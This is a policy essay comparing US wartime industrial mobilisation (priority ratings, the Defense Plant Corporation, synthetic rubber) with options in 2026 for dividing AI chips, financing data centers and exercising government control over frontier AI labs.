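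Few chips may be moving under the January rule, because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under license, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). License applications are normally confidential, which makes the policy hard to judge from outside. On November 19 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). A board that divided chips openly would have to publish its totals routinely, or claimants could not tell whether it was treating them fairly.

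### The GAIN AI Act and its successor

Congress came close to giving American buyers priority for advanced chips by law. The GAIN AI Act, as Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren submitted it in September 2025, would have applied to sales of advanced chips to buyers in embargoed countries such as China (Congressional Record, 2025). Before such a sale, the seller would have had to advertise the price and quantity to Americans and wait at least 15 business days. Any American buyer could then have bought some or all of the chips on the same terms through a public portal run by the Commerce Department. The seller would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders. The bill would not have given Americans priority over buyers in countries that weren't embargoed, such as Britain or Japan.

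Supporters of the bill argued that chips were scarce. Brad Carson, president of a group that lobbied for it, said every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Senate NDAA Includes US First AI Chip Sales Provision*). This is true when packaging or memory limits output, because older chips such as the H200 need both, but it holds less well when American buyers lack electricity, since the extra chips would sit in storage.

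Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign buyers will offer less if they know somebody else can take over the deal at the last minute, and that the bill's wording was vague enough for officials to second-guess almost any seller. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the bill covered older chips and revived parts of a Biden-era export rule. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the bill. The administration wanted American chips to flood world markets and feared the bill would conflict with its recent deals on sales to China.

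The Senate passed the measure on October 9, 2025, as part of its annual defense bill. The House version did not include it, and by December it was not expected to survive, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Congress left it out after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, says that the H200 rule adopted the measure's core principles. That is partly right, because the rule includes a test for delays to American orders. But it lacks the public notice and the right to buy, so an American customer may never learn of a sale to object to.

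Banks's next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, was close to passing in early December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it in the new defense bill, and the last committee chairman they needed approved it on December 3. The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The July version also required Commerce to certify to Congress that exports of lesser chips would not undermine American supply or divert foundry capacity. None of these measures puts the military ahead of other American buyers. The government would have to use the Defense Production Act to do that.

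### One quarter's chips, divided two ways

Suppose a federal board has 100,000 AI chips of one type to distribute in one quarter. (All numbers here are invented.) The military, a government-run national AI project, the commercial labs, hospitals and allied governments together ask for 170,000. Each has asked for extra chips as a precaution, and they have enough buildings and electricity to run only 120,000 in total.

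Under priority ratings, the board gives the military and the national project the top grade, A-1. The labs hold defense contracts, so they can apply the same rating to 40,000 of the 60,000 chips they want. A-1 orders now total 120,000 chips, more than the whole supply, and the board has to fill the oldest first. The national project applied earliest, so it gets everything it asked for. The military comes next, the labs get the last 20,000, and the hospitals and allies get nothing.

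Under allotments, the board asks every claimant where its chips will go, how much unused power is connected there, when the building will be ready and what work the chips will do. It adds up the answers before allotting any chips.

| Claimant | Chips requested | Chips it can power | Received under ratings | Idle for lack of power | Received under allotments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 30,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |
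| National AI project | 50,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Commercial labs | 60,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Hospitals | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Allies | 25,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 14,000 |
| Total | 170,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |

Under the ratings, 30,000 chips sit in storage while hospitals that could have used 4,000 at once have none. The overclaiming comes to light only if somebody inspects the warehouses after delivery. With allotments, the board can see on paper that there is nowhere to run 50,000 of the requested chips. It still has to cut 20,000 from genuine claims, and it cannot use a formula to decide whether the national project matters more than the labs' customers.

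Allotments also discourage contractors from requesting more than they need. A lab that needed chips for a defense contract would have to draw them from the military's 18,000, just as a tank builder's suppliers drew on the Army's steel allotment. The military would therefore have a reason to question the request.

If the board checks how much power claimants have, they will exaggerate it by the next quarter. For example, the national project might rent space in a lab's data center, and both might list the same 15 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the board would then overcount capacity by 10,000 chips. It could catch this by keeping a register of sites and their electricity meters.

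The national project's share needs the closest attention. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the government might use its allocation power to take so much computing that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. The result could resemble nationalization even if the labs' owners kept their stock. She adds that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act appears to allow this, but that people disagree about whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In the example, the ratings move toward shutting the labs out of frontier training, though nobody chose that outcome, because the labs get only a third of the new chips they requested and must also serve their customers.

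### What would be easier than dividing steel

The board would deal with far fewer companies than the WPB did. The WPB's Production Requirements Plan collapsed because forms from 10,000 contractors overwhelmed it. A handful of chip designers, cloud companies and labs account for most of the trade in AI chips, so officials could probably collect their order books in a few weeks.

The board could also use chips that are already installed. Once a shipyard has cut a steel plate, nobody else can use it, but a chip works for years and its owner can reassign it within hours. Suppose 400,000 chips are already running when the board receives its 100,000. Over a 90-day quarter, the existing chips provide 864 million chip-hours, and the new ones provide about 108 million if they arrive at a steady rate. Taking one hour in eight on the existing chips would therefore give the board as much computing as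 the entire new supply, without waiting for deliveries or grid connections.

In an emergency lasting a few months, this would be the better method, because most installed chips are in the United States and most chip factories are abroad. It would not work for long on its own, because a board that ignored new chips would soon control only a small part of total capacity. If Epoch AI is right that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, more than three-quarters of that capacity was less than a year old.

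Renting chips by the hour would reduce waste. Agencies could not trade their unused steel under the WPB's plan, but a military office with 2,000 idle chips could rent them to a hospital for a week. The board should therefore allot chip-hours wherever it can, and whole chips only to users who need them on their own premises.

A government can also stretch the supply by using older chips and better software. Hospitals that use AI to draft letters and summarize records may not need the newest model or the newest chip. The IEA estimates that the energy an AI system uses for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If the need for chips fell as quickly, the hospitals could do the same work a year later with 400 chips instead of 4,000, a far larger saving than wartime engineers could make in the steel for a tank.

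### What would be harder

The same progress makes claims for chips unreliable. Tasks for AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text, so hospitals that moved from drafting letters to running agents might need more chips than before. Labs' claims are also hard to check because a lab can always train a larger model or run more experiments, whereas a War Production Board analyst could compare a request for steel with the weight of the finished tank. Inspectors could check whether a lab has enough power to run its chips, but that would not tell them whether the work is worth doing.

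The foreign factories are a more serious problem. The government can order Nvidia, an American company, to deliver to the Pentagon first. It has no such power over TSMC's plants in Taiwan or the memory makers in South Korea, and without them the board would soon have nothing to divide. The allies in the example are therefore suppliers as well as claimants. If the ratings left them with nothing, they might keep more of their own output, a risk the WPB did not face with steel from American mills.

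Chips are also harder to move between users than steel. Google and Amazon design processors for their own data centers and software, and a lab that has built everything around Nvidia's chips could not readily use them. Officials would do better to claim computing time on these chips and leave them where they are. Even chips from one company differ so much between generations that a simple count is a poor measure of computing capacity. The Commerce Department sets export limits by processing power and memory speed, and a board would need similar measures, with separate allotments for training and for running models.

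A claimant with plenty of electricity might still lack the cooling and wiring to run new chips in old buildings. According to the IEA, the power that AI servers draw in a given space rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027, when a single rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

A delivery record does not show who is using a chip, because a customer on another continent can rent it remotely. For this reason, the January rule requires exporters to list certain remote users, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. A domestic board would need similar reports from cloud companies, which treat that information as a commercial secret. Dividing new chips over a long period would probably be harder for the board than dividing steel was for the WPB, although borrowing existing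 computing time for a few months would be easier.

### Signs of failure

An administrator using priority ratings should track the share of orders with the top rating. A rise in that share from 5 percent to 20 would be reason enough to switch to allotments. By late 1941, so many orders had high ratings that suppliers could learn almost nothing from them about which orders to fill first. A flood of requests for exceptions from one group of users would be another warning, as it was during the war.

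If the board allots chips, the most useful figure would be the number still switched off a month after delivery. The administrator should also compare the rental price of computing with the use of government chips. If the price is climbing while chips at a federal site sit idle, the board has given that site too many. The board would lose this signal if it fixed rental prices.

Officials could compare the chips shipped to a foreign country with the power available to its data centers, since a large surplus of chips suggests that buyers are sending them elsewhere. Tracking the chips would also help, and the Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass together with the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold overseas. Nvidia has announced that it will make some foreign cloud customers install software that can track its processors for government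 audits.

Figures on how busy the chips are need more caution, because a claimant that fears losing its allotment can keep its chips busy with pointless jobs. An inspector would find that harder to spot than steel lying unused in a shipyard.

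## Paying for new capacity and owning it

Ratings and allotments could not produce a weapon if no factory had the tools to make it. In the summer of 1940 the government wanted companies to build plants quickly, but many refused, even when officials offered to lend them the whole cost.

### Why companies would not build

In June 1940 Knudsen asked the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency created during the Depression, to finance an aircraft engine plant near Cincinnati. Curtiss-Wright, the country's largest aircraft manufacturer, would run it. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* sets out the terms. The RFC would lend the full cost of the plant at 3 percent interest and another $22 million, interest-free, for working capital. Curtiss-Wright would own the plant and repay the principal only through sales to the Army and Navy, at $800 for each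 engine sold. Clifford Durr, the RFC's general counsel, objected that the company would get a factory without risking anything, but Curtiss-Wright turned the offer down.

The company feared that military orders would stop long before it had paid for the plant, and civilian airlines could not use 12,000 engines a year. A law inspired by anger over First World War profits also capped its profit at 8 percent of the contract price. The extra $800 on each engine would have made its profits look larger than they were.

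Other industries had similar worries. Eugene Grace, the head of Bethlehem Steel, said new mills would have no commercial value after the emergency, so "we are not warranted in spending our stockholders' money." Machine tool makers remembered that the War Department had abruptly canceled their contracts at the end of the previous war. These fears were reasonable, since a factory that sold only to the government would be worth very little once the government stopped buying.

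### Tax write-offs and bank loans

Bankers and the business members of Roosevelt's Advisory Commission wanted private investors to pay for the plants. In August 1940 the commission introduced a contract under which a bank would lend the construction money and the government would repay the bank in 60 monthly installments. But the company had to finish the plant before it received the certificate that started the payments. The government also had to hold enough cash to repay the entire loan, so it would pay interest on money it did not need to borrow. In 1941 Curtiss-Wright went back to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC).

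The tax write-off, which Congress approved in October 1940, was more popular. A company could deduct 20 percent of the cost of a defense plant from its taxable income each year for five years, instead of the usual 5 percent for buildings and 10 percent for equipment. Suppose a company put up a $10 million building and paid tax at 40 percent (both numbers are invented). The usual deduction would save it $200,000 in tax each year. The write-off would save it $800,000 a year, or $4 million over five years. If the building then became worthless, the company would have to hope that five years of profits had covered the remaining $6 million.

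Companies used the write-off for about $6.5 billion of facilities, roughly a quarter of manufacturing investment just before and during the war. Most of the projects were small, and those the War Department certified cost less than $300,000 on average. The write-off suited a firm expanding a factory it expected to keep, but was much less help with a large plant that only the Army needed.

### How a Defense Plant Corporation lease worked

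Durr thought that if the government was going to put up most of the money, it should own the plants and lease them to companies that knew how to run them. He and his deputy, Hans Klagsbrunn, drafted the necessary powers, which Congress passed in June 1940. In August the RFC set up the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC). A typical project went through these steps:

1. The War Department or another sponsoring agency asked for a plant.
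2. The sponsor agreed to pay part of the cost at once and the rest when Congress appropriated the money.
3. The DPC's lawyers drew up a standard contract, often within a day.
4. The DPC paid for the building and equipment and kept the title to them.
5. The company leased the plant, managed it, and sold its output.
6. After the war, the company had an option to buy the plant.

This arrangement let a sponsor start plants costing up to two and a half times the money it had, so an Army office with $40 million could start $100 million of plants. The government took the risk that nobody would want the factory in peacetime, and the company took the ordinary risks of running it.

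The best-documented lease, with Alcoa, was also one of the worst. In 1941 the DPC's staff had a deal ready with Reynolds Metals, a newcomer to aluminum smelting, when Jesse Jones, who controlled the RFC and its offshoots, took over the negotiations. He gave Alcoa, which had a monopoly on raw aluminum, the job of building all 600 million pounds of new annual capacity, of which Reynolds would operate 100 million. Alcoa would keep 15 percent of the net profits from the government's plants and pay the rest as rent, while the DPC would cover any losses. If demand fell far enough, the government's plants would also have to cut production twice as much as Alcoa's own. Jones's bargaining helped delay construction, and less than 10 percent of the new capacity was ready at the time of Pearl Harbor.

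By the end of the war the DPC had financed more than 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion and owned 10 to 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity. About four-fifths of its money went into aviation, metals and synthetic rubber.

| Industry | Share of US production from DPC investments |
|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | 96 percent |
| Magnesium | 90 percent |
| Aircraft and aircraft engines | 71 percent |
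| Aluminum smelting and refining | 58 percent |

American Affairs also credits the DPC with about two-thirds of all new private industrial capacity, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If $6.5 billion was a quarter of manufacturing investment, the total was about $26 billion, and the DPC's share was closer to 35 percent.

The DPC also ordered machine tools before anyone knew which factory would need them. With these "pool orders", the DPC guaranteed the toolmaker a sale and paid 30 percent of the price in advance, and it could then send the tools to the most urgent projects. Pool orders covered almost half of the machine tools the country made between 1941 and 1945.

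This speed weakened financial control. Postwar auditors complained of an "excessive disregard of cost" and found that the DPC had never worked out how much it had invested in each plant. When companies began returning the plants, the DPC could not be sure it had got them all back.

### Synthetic rubber

In early 1942 Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia cut off 97 percent of the American rubber supply. The economist Alexander Field blames Jones for much of the shortage that followed. Field's *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (2026) describes how the country could have prepared by storing natural rubber, growing guayule (a desert shrub that contains rubber), or making synthetic rubber.

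In 1930, the year of the first Industrial Mobilization Plan, the Army sent Eisenhower to inspect plantations of guayule, a rubber-producing shrub, in California, Texas and Mexico. He recommended subsidizing 400,000 acres, enough for about 71,400 long tons (160 million pounds) of rubber a year. Nobody acted on his report. Congress funded a guayule program in March 1942, but the shrub takes four years to mature.

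The rubber stockpile was the simplest protection. In June 1941 the Office of Production Management set a target of 1.2 million long tons. Stocks peaked the next April at 634,000 tons, less than the country had used in 1941. Jones had held out for lower prices, arguing that growers would hold back supply if he bid aggressively. In February 1941 he had also canceled a plan for synthetic rubber plants, on the grounds that the stockpile would last three years.

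The plan Jones canceled came from Standard Oil of New Jersey. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, traces the company's interest to its patent-sharing agreements with IG Farben, the German chemical cartel. When Frank Howard, a Standard executive, visited the Army and Navy Munitions Board in January 1939, he found no sign of a plan in case the rubber supply was lost. Standard knew far more about the subject than anyone in the government, but it also had a commercial interest in it.

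The main wartime synthetic rubber was three parts butadiene to one part styrene. Industry already made styrene commercially, but not butadiene. Standard wanted to make butadiene from oil refinery byproducts, by a process nobody had tried on a large scale. Producers could also make it from alcohol, in plants that were simpler and quicker to build, and the country could distill the alcohol from its surplus grain. Officials added alcohol plants to the program in 1942. By the end of June 1944 these had supplied 321,000 of the program's 425,000 long tons of butadiene, while the four plants using Standard's preferred process had supplied 65,000.

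The table is in long tons, except for the 1941 synthetic figure, which comes from a second article in American Affairs. The 1944 and 1945 synthetic figures are rough estimates based on Field's totals for butadiene and rubber.

| Year | Rubber of all kinds used | Natural rubber left at year's end | Synthetic rubber made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 781,000 | | 230 tons |
| 1942 | 394,000 | | Very little |
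| 1943 | 489,000 | 140,000 | Under 200,000, against 400,000 planned |
| 1944 | 711,000 | 94,000 | Probably over 600,000 |
| 1945 | | 45,000 | Perhaps 500,000 by the end of the war |

That second article calls the program one of the most successful industrial policies in American history and says output passed a million tons in 1945. This is probably a cumulative total, because Field puts production for the whole war at 1.34 million long tons. He is much less impressed by the program, because the synthetic rubber arrived too late to help in 1943 and almost every product made with it also needed natural rubber. By 1944, unusable synthetic was piling up while the natural rubber ran out.

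The 51 plants cost about $700 million to build and $2 million a day to run, or nearly $2.2 billion including two years of operation. Field calculates that the government could have bought and stored the same amount of natural rubber for $780 million. His estimate assumes that it could have bought another 1.34 million long tons, more than a record year's imports, without raising the price above 20 cents a pound. Jones argued, with some reason, that it probably could not. But buying and storing rubber would still have been cheaper at any price up to about 66 cents a pound. More seriously, natural rubber keeps for only three to five years, so officials would have had to buy most of it shortly before the war, when they were least sure they would need it.

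### Converting the car industry

Existing factories could sometimes do the work of new ones. Around the end of 1940, Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed using spare capacity in car plants to build aircraft. Most car executives and many federal officials rejected the idea at first. According to the historian Tassava, the car companies fully converted to war work only in 1942 and did not contribute much to aircraft production until 1943, more than two years after Reuther's proposal.

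The companies caused part of this delay by continuing to make cars through 1941, when sales were good. Some of it was unavoidable, because a press that stamps car doors needs new tooling to make wings, and workers have to learn the new job. Merchant shipbuilding moved faster because the Maritime Commission had been reviving the industry since 1936 and was ready to pay for new shipyards.

### Whether forced expansion raised productivity

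Kuznets doubted the belief, common among Americans after the war, that wartime experience had made their factories more efficient. To compare wartime and peacetime output, he had to convert spending on weapons into prewar prices, but most of the weapons had no prewar price. He therefore needed to know how efficiently the war plants used labor and materials, and he had almost no data on this.

In *National Product, 1939-1943*, Kuznets (1945) tried three assumptions about the efficiency of war production. He set the 1939 efficiency of comparable industries, such as metalworking and chemicals, at 100, and supposed that the civilian economy had since improved by 5 percent, to 105. For munitions and war construction in the first half of 1943 he tried 80, 105 and 130. He preferred 80, which is 76 percent of 105, and this is the basis for the claim that war industries ran at about 75 percent of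 normal efficiency. The figure of 80 was an informed guess based on "scattered evidence" that war plants used workers and materials lavishly. On his figures, the $81.3 billion of war output in 1943 was worth about $45 billion in 1939 prices under the lowest assumption and $65 billion under the highest.

Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, avoided the worst of this problem by comparing 1941 and 1948, two years of mostly civilian production. He measured total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. He calculated its growth by subtracting 0.7 times labor growth and 0.3 times capital growth from output growth. He reports that productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, after rising by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. He thinks the war forced companies to make unfamiliar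 products, and that most of what they learned became useless when they stopped making them.

His capital figures include the government's factories, which added about 8 percent to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 32 percent in 1948. Some of this equipment was specialized and of little use by 1948, so counting it would lower measured productivity. Leaving out the government's capital would reduce the decline to about 0.5 percent a year but would not eliminate it.

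Field's estimates for the war years are more dramatic and less reliable. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that manufacturing productivity fell 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. But a B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24, and there was no market to show whether it was worth three B-24s. If it was, productivity did much better than Field believes.

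Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023) used monthly records from 61 aircraft plants with 204 production lines, each making one model. The armed forces tended to send orders to plants that were already productive, so simply comparing orders with productivity would confuse cause and effect. Ilzetzki therefore predicted each line's orders from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. If the Air Force needed more bombers, for instance, orders would rise at a bomber plant however well it was run.

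He found that a 1 percent increase in demand raised a line's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The gains were 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were already using their workers and equipment intensively. Managers there moved from building planes almost by hand to assembly-line methods, sent more work to subcontractors, and did more to reduce absenteeism.

These findings are compatible with Field's, because Ilzetzki compared production lines and did not measure manufacturing as a whole. A plant can get better every month at making B-24s and lose much of that progress when it switches to B-29s. Even Kuznets assumed that efficiency in munitions had risen by two-thirds since 1939, from a very low level. Pressure evidently helps when a factory makes the same thing for long enough, but that is a poor reason to expect a crash program to leave the whole economy more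 productive.

### What Washington owns and finances in 2026

Companies are building AI data centers with their own and their investors' money, and they have customers waiting. The federal government mostly finances the industries around them.

*The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counts federal shareholdings in 40 companies, in industries including chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy. In July, Fortune (2026) put the amount invested at $27 billion. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* gives only $10 billion, probably because it counted fewer deals. Even $27 billion is less than a quarter of the $115 billion that OpenAI alone had projected it would spend between 2024 and 2029.

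The best-known holding is 9.9 percent of Intel, which the government acquired in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. Much of this was grant money that Intel was already due to receive under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, so the purchase gave Intel less new money for construction than the price suggests. Part of the stock is in escrow until Intel meets targets in a Pentagon program. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the profits from it. The DPC received a particular factory for its money, but the government now owns stock in a company, which could earn taxpayers a good return even if Intel adds no production lines.

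Federal ownership may both attract and deter private investment. Mark Malek, whose firm owns Intel shares, told Fortune (2026) that the government's investment had turned the company around. But his firm had not bought more because he did not know what would happen if the government withdrew. Senator Sanders wants the government to go much further and own half of the largest AI companies, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the idea.

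The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is closer to public capacity, since it uses the national laboratories' own computers. The executive order that created it cannot appropriate money, so the program depends on the department's budget and on partners. In October 2025 the department announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The department would host the machines, companies would supply the equipment and capital, and both would share the computing time. This nearly reverses the DPC's arrangement, in which the government paid for the plant and the company ran it.

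The department has also offered land. In July 2025 it chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina where private developers could build data centers and power plants. It is unclear how much they had built by December 2026.

Federal loans and purchase commitments mainly support energy and materials. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy shares in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner. It also promised the company a minimum price for ten years and a buyer for the magnets from a new plant. Like the DPC's pool orders, that promise removes the risk that makes a company hesitate to build.

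### Where public money would help with AI

Public money adds capacity only if it pays for something companies would not have built. The Three Mile Island loan made the reactor's restart cheaper for Constellation but probably added no capacity, since the company had announced the restart more than a year earlier, with a 20-year contract to sell the power to Microsoft. A federal data center for ordinary AI work could even displace private capacity. While chip packaging and transformers are scarce, the government would be buying equipment that a private company would otherwise have installed, and the country would end up with about the same amount of computing.

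Companies have little reason to pay for spare capacity that stands idle until an emergency, or for data centers built for secret work, which have few other customers. The most important thing they have little reason to pay for is plants in the United States that could replace some of the chip production and packaging now in Taiwan. That supply is at risk much as the rubber supply was in 1940, though chips are less suited to stockpiling. An American packaging plant might never compete with TSMC's on cost in normal times, but the government could own it and lease it to an experienced company, as the DPC did with its plants. The government should also support more than one supplier or process. It should get technical advice from people who do not work for the bidders, because a company's commercial plans can easily become the government's, as Standard Oil's plan for butadiene did.

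Pool orders would work well for transformers and turbines. The government could order standard models in advance and resell them to whichever projects were ready. Long runs of one design would also give manufacturers the conditions under which the aircraft plants in Ilzetzki's study improved. If demand for AI collapsed, the government would be left with equipment that utilities could still use.

Chips are the worst part of a data center for the state to own because they become obsolete fastest. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a data center costs $10 billion, with $7 billion going to chips and the rest to land, the building and power supply, and that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years. After four years, new chips with the same computing power would cost only $1.75 billion, so the government's chips would have lost most of their value. The Defense Plant Corporation's aluminum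 plants became obsolete much more slowly.

The government should therefore own the parts that last and let companies own the chips. It could build the site and its power supply, lease them to a lab on standard terms, and reserve a share of the computing time for emergencies at a price agreed in advance. The lab would replace its chips whenever that made commercial sense. The building could also become outdated, since newer chips need more power and cooling in the same space, so the lease would have to specify who pays to refit it. If private investment in AI fell sharply, the government could also buy unfinished sites cheaply instead of building its own, though it would first need reason to think the country would want the capacity.

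## Forms of government control over a frontier lab and where each would fail

A government that owned a lab's building and power supply would still have no say over which models the lab trained there. For that, it would need some control over the company, but not necessarily any of its stock. In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the think tank Convergence Analysis doubted that Washington would choose nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company. They expected soft nationalization, in which the government gradually gains control through laws, contracts and oversight while the owners keep their shares.

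### Seven forms of control

The table starts with the form that takes least from the company. A government can combine several, as Washington did in 2026.

| Form | What the government decides | What the lab still decides | Nearest wartime precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | What it buys and on what conditions | Whether to sell, and how to serve everyone else | An ordinary munitions contract |
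| Testing before release | Which models to examine, and whether to ask for a delay | What to build and, officially, when to release it | Army inspection of finished guns, though only those the Army was buying |
| Security rules | Who may work on or use the leading models, and how the lab guards the weights | Its research and products | A 1940 rule that foreigners needed a department's written consent to work on secret contracts |
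| Compulsory orders | Which work comes first, and possibly what the lab supplies | How to do the work, and what to do with spare capacity | WPB ratings and directives |
| A shareholding with a veto | Matters listed in the terms of the shares, such as a sale or closure | Research and daily business | None close, though the RFC held shares in thousands of banks during the Depression |
| Government ownership with the company as operator | The mission, the budget and who may use the model | Hiring, methods and daily management | Defense Plant Corporation leases |
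| One national project | Goals, staff, secrecy and release | Almost nothing | The Manhattan Project |

### Contracts and testing

A contract gives the government a say only over what it buys. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed a contract for work on classified systems in February 2026, a day after the government acted against Anthropic in their dispute over terms. Competition between suppliers therefore gives officials some bargaining power, but they lose it when one product is much better than the rest or too deeply embedded to remove. The first sign of failure would be an agency still depending on a product months after deciding to drop it, roughly as the military has with Claude.

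Testing before release went much further in 2026 than the official documents suggest. In May, the Commerce Department's testing center signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before the public could use them. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A June 2 White House order kept the reviews voluntary. Ten days later, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. The public lost access altogether, presumably because a company selling over the internet cannot easily tell which customers are foreign.

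On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. The administration approved a broad launch by July 8. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June.

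An essay in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit that Congress had not authorized. That may be correct, but it may not protect the labs much. Commerce used an existing export law against Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to a request, so neither case involved a new permit requirement that a judge could strike down.

The administration finalized its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The large companies have read the rules, but most developers of open models have not, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes the campaign to publish them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, or whether a lab could share a model with a foreign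 government.

Officials would know that testing was failing if two models of similar ability received different treatment for no reason that outsiders could discover. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* already described a system of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. A second sign would be a dangerous ability turning up in a model that the rules exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan in August was to exempt lower-cost open models, whose weights anyone can download. Holding back a lab's secret model does little good if people can download one nearly as capable.

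### Security rules and compulsory orders

The case for security rules rests on a RAND Corporation finding, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, that a company may be unable to protect its weights from a determined foreign government without official help. The rules could require background checks, guarded buildings and limits on who can copy the weights. Export law could also apply to a lab's employees, because showing controlled technology to a foreign worker inside the United States can count as an export. If officials applied that law strictly, they could decide who works on a model as well as who buys it.

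The first sign of failure would be senior researchers sitting idle while they wait for clearance, and managers staffing new projects with whoever is already cleared. Labs recruit worldwide, so this could happen within weeks.

A compulsory order works best when officials can count what they ordered. They can check whether a lab gave the Pentagon the use of 10,000 chips for a month, as the War Production Board could check a shipment of steel, but they cannot easily tell whether researchers ordered to develop a new capability tried hard. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is the only known 2026 step toward such an order. The first sign of failure would be work that arrives on time and meets the specification but that nobody in the government uses.

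### Shares, leases and a national project

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, with Anthropic staying out. Senator Sanders's bill for half-ownership, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would place the stock in a fund resembling Norway's, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI* (2026). With half the votes, the government could do much more than veto company decisions.

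A government can use a veto for purposes other than the one that justified it. The administration obtained a special share in U.S. Steel on national security grounds and then used its influence to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. A government that profits from a lab's sales also has a reason to test that lab's models leniently. If reviewers began to clear models from a partly government-owned lab faster than models from its competitors, the shareholding would already be damaging the safety system.

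Under a lease, the government would own the computers and perhaps the weights, and a company would run them. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, recommended something close to this in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024). He pointed to the national laboratories, which companies and universities run for the government. The laboratories have kept nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years, own some of the world's fastest computers, and could work with several AI companies while protecting each one's intellectual property. The Genesis Mission already uses these laboratories, but not the private labs' models.

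The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* uses the same history as a warning. The op-ed, which OODA Loop excerpted, says that the Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb plants in 1946 and put weapons ahead of electricity that might have cost consumers almost nothing. That price is hard to believe, since nuclear plants are expensive to build whoever owns them. But the point about priorities is fair, and it matters more for AI because the labs already have so many civilian customers. A lease would be failing if the operator kept its best researchers on its own products and the government's model fell behind those products.

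Nobody had started a single national project by December 2026, although officials had raised the idea. A congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project in 2024, and the energy secretary spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" the next year. The earliest warning that such a project was failing would probably be that it passed every safety check on schedule while its engineers complained to one another, which would mean their objections were not reaching the people in charge.

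### Forecasts and proposals

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that some form of government project would begin in 2027 or 2028. He argued that no government would leave a decisive military technology to a startup, that private labs could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies, and that only the state had a chain of command fit for such a weapon. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, but thought the project might legally be a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government.

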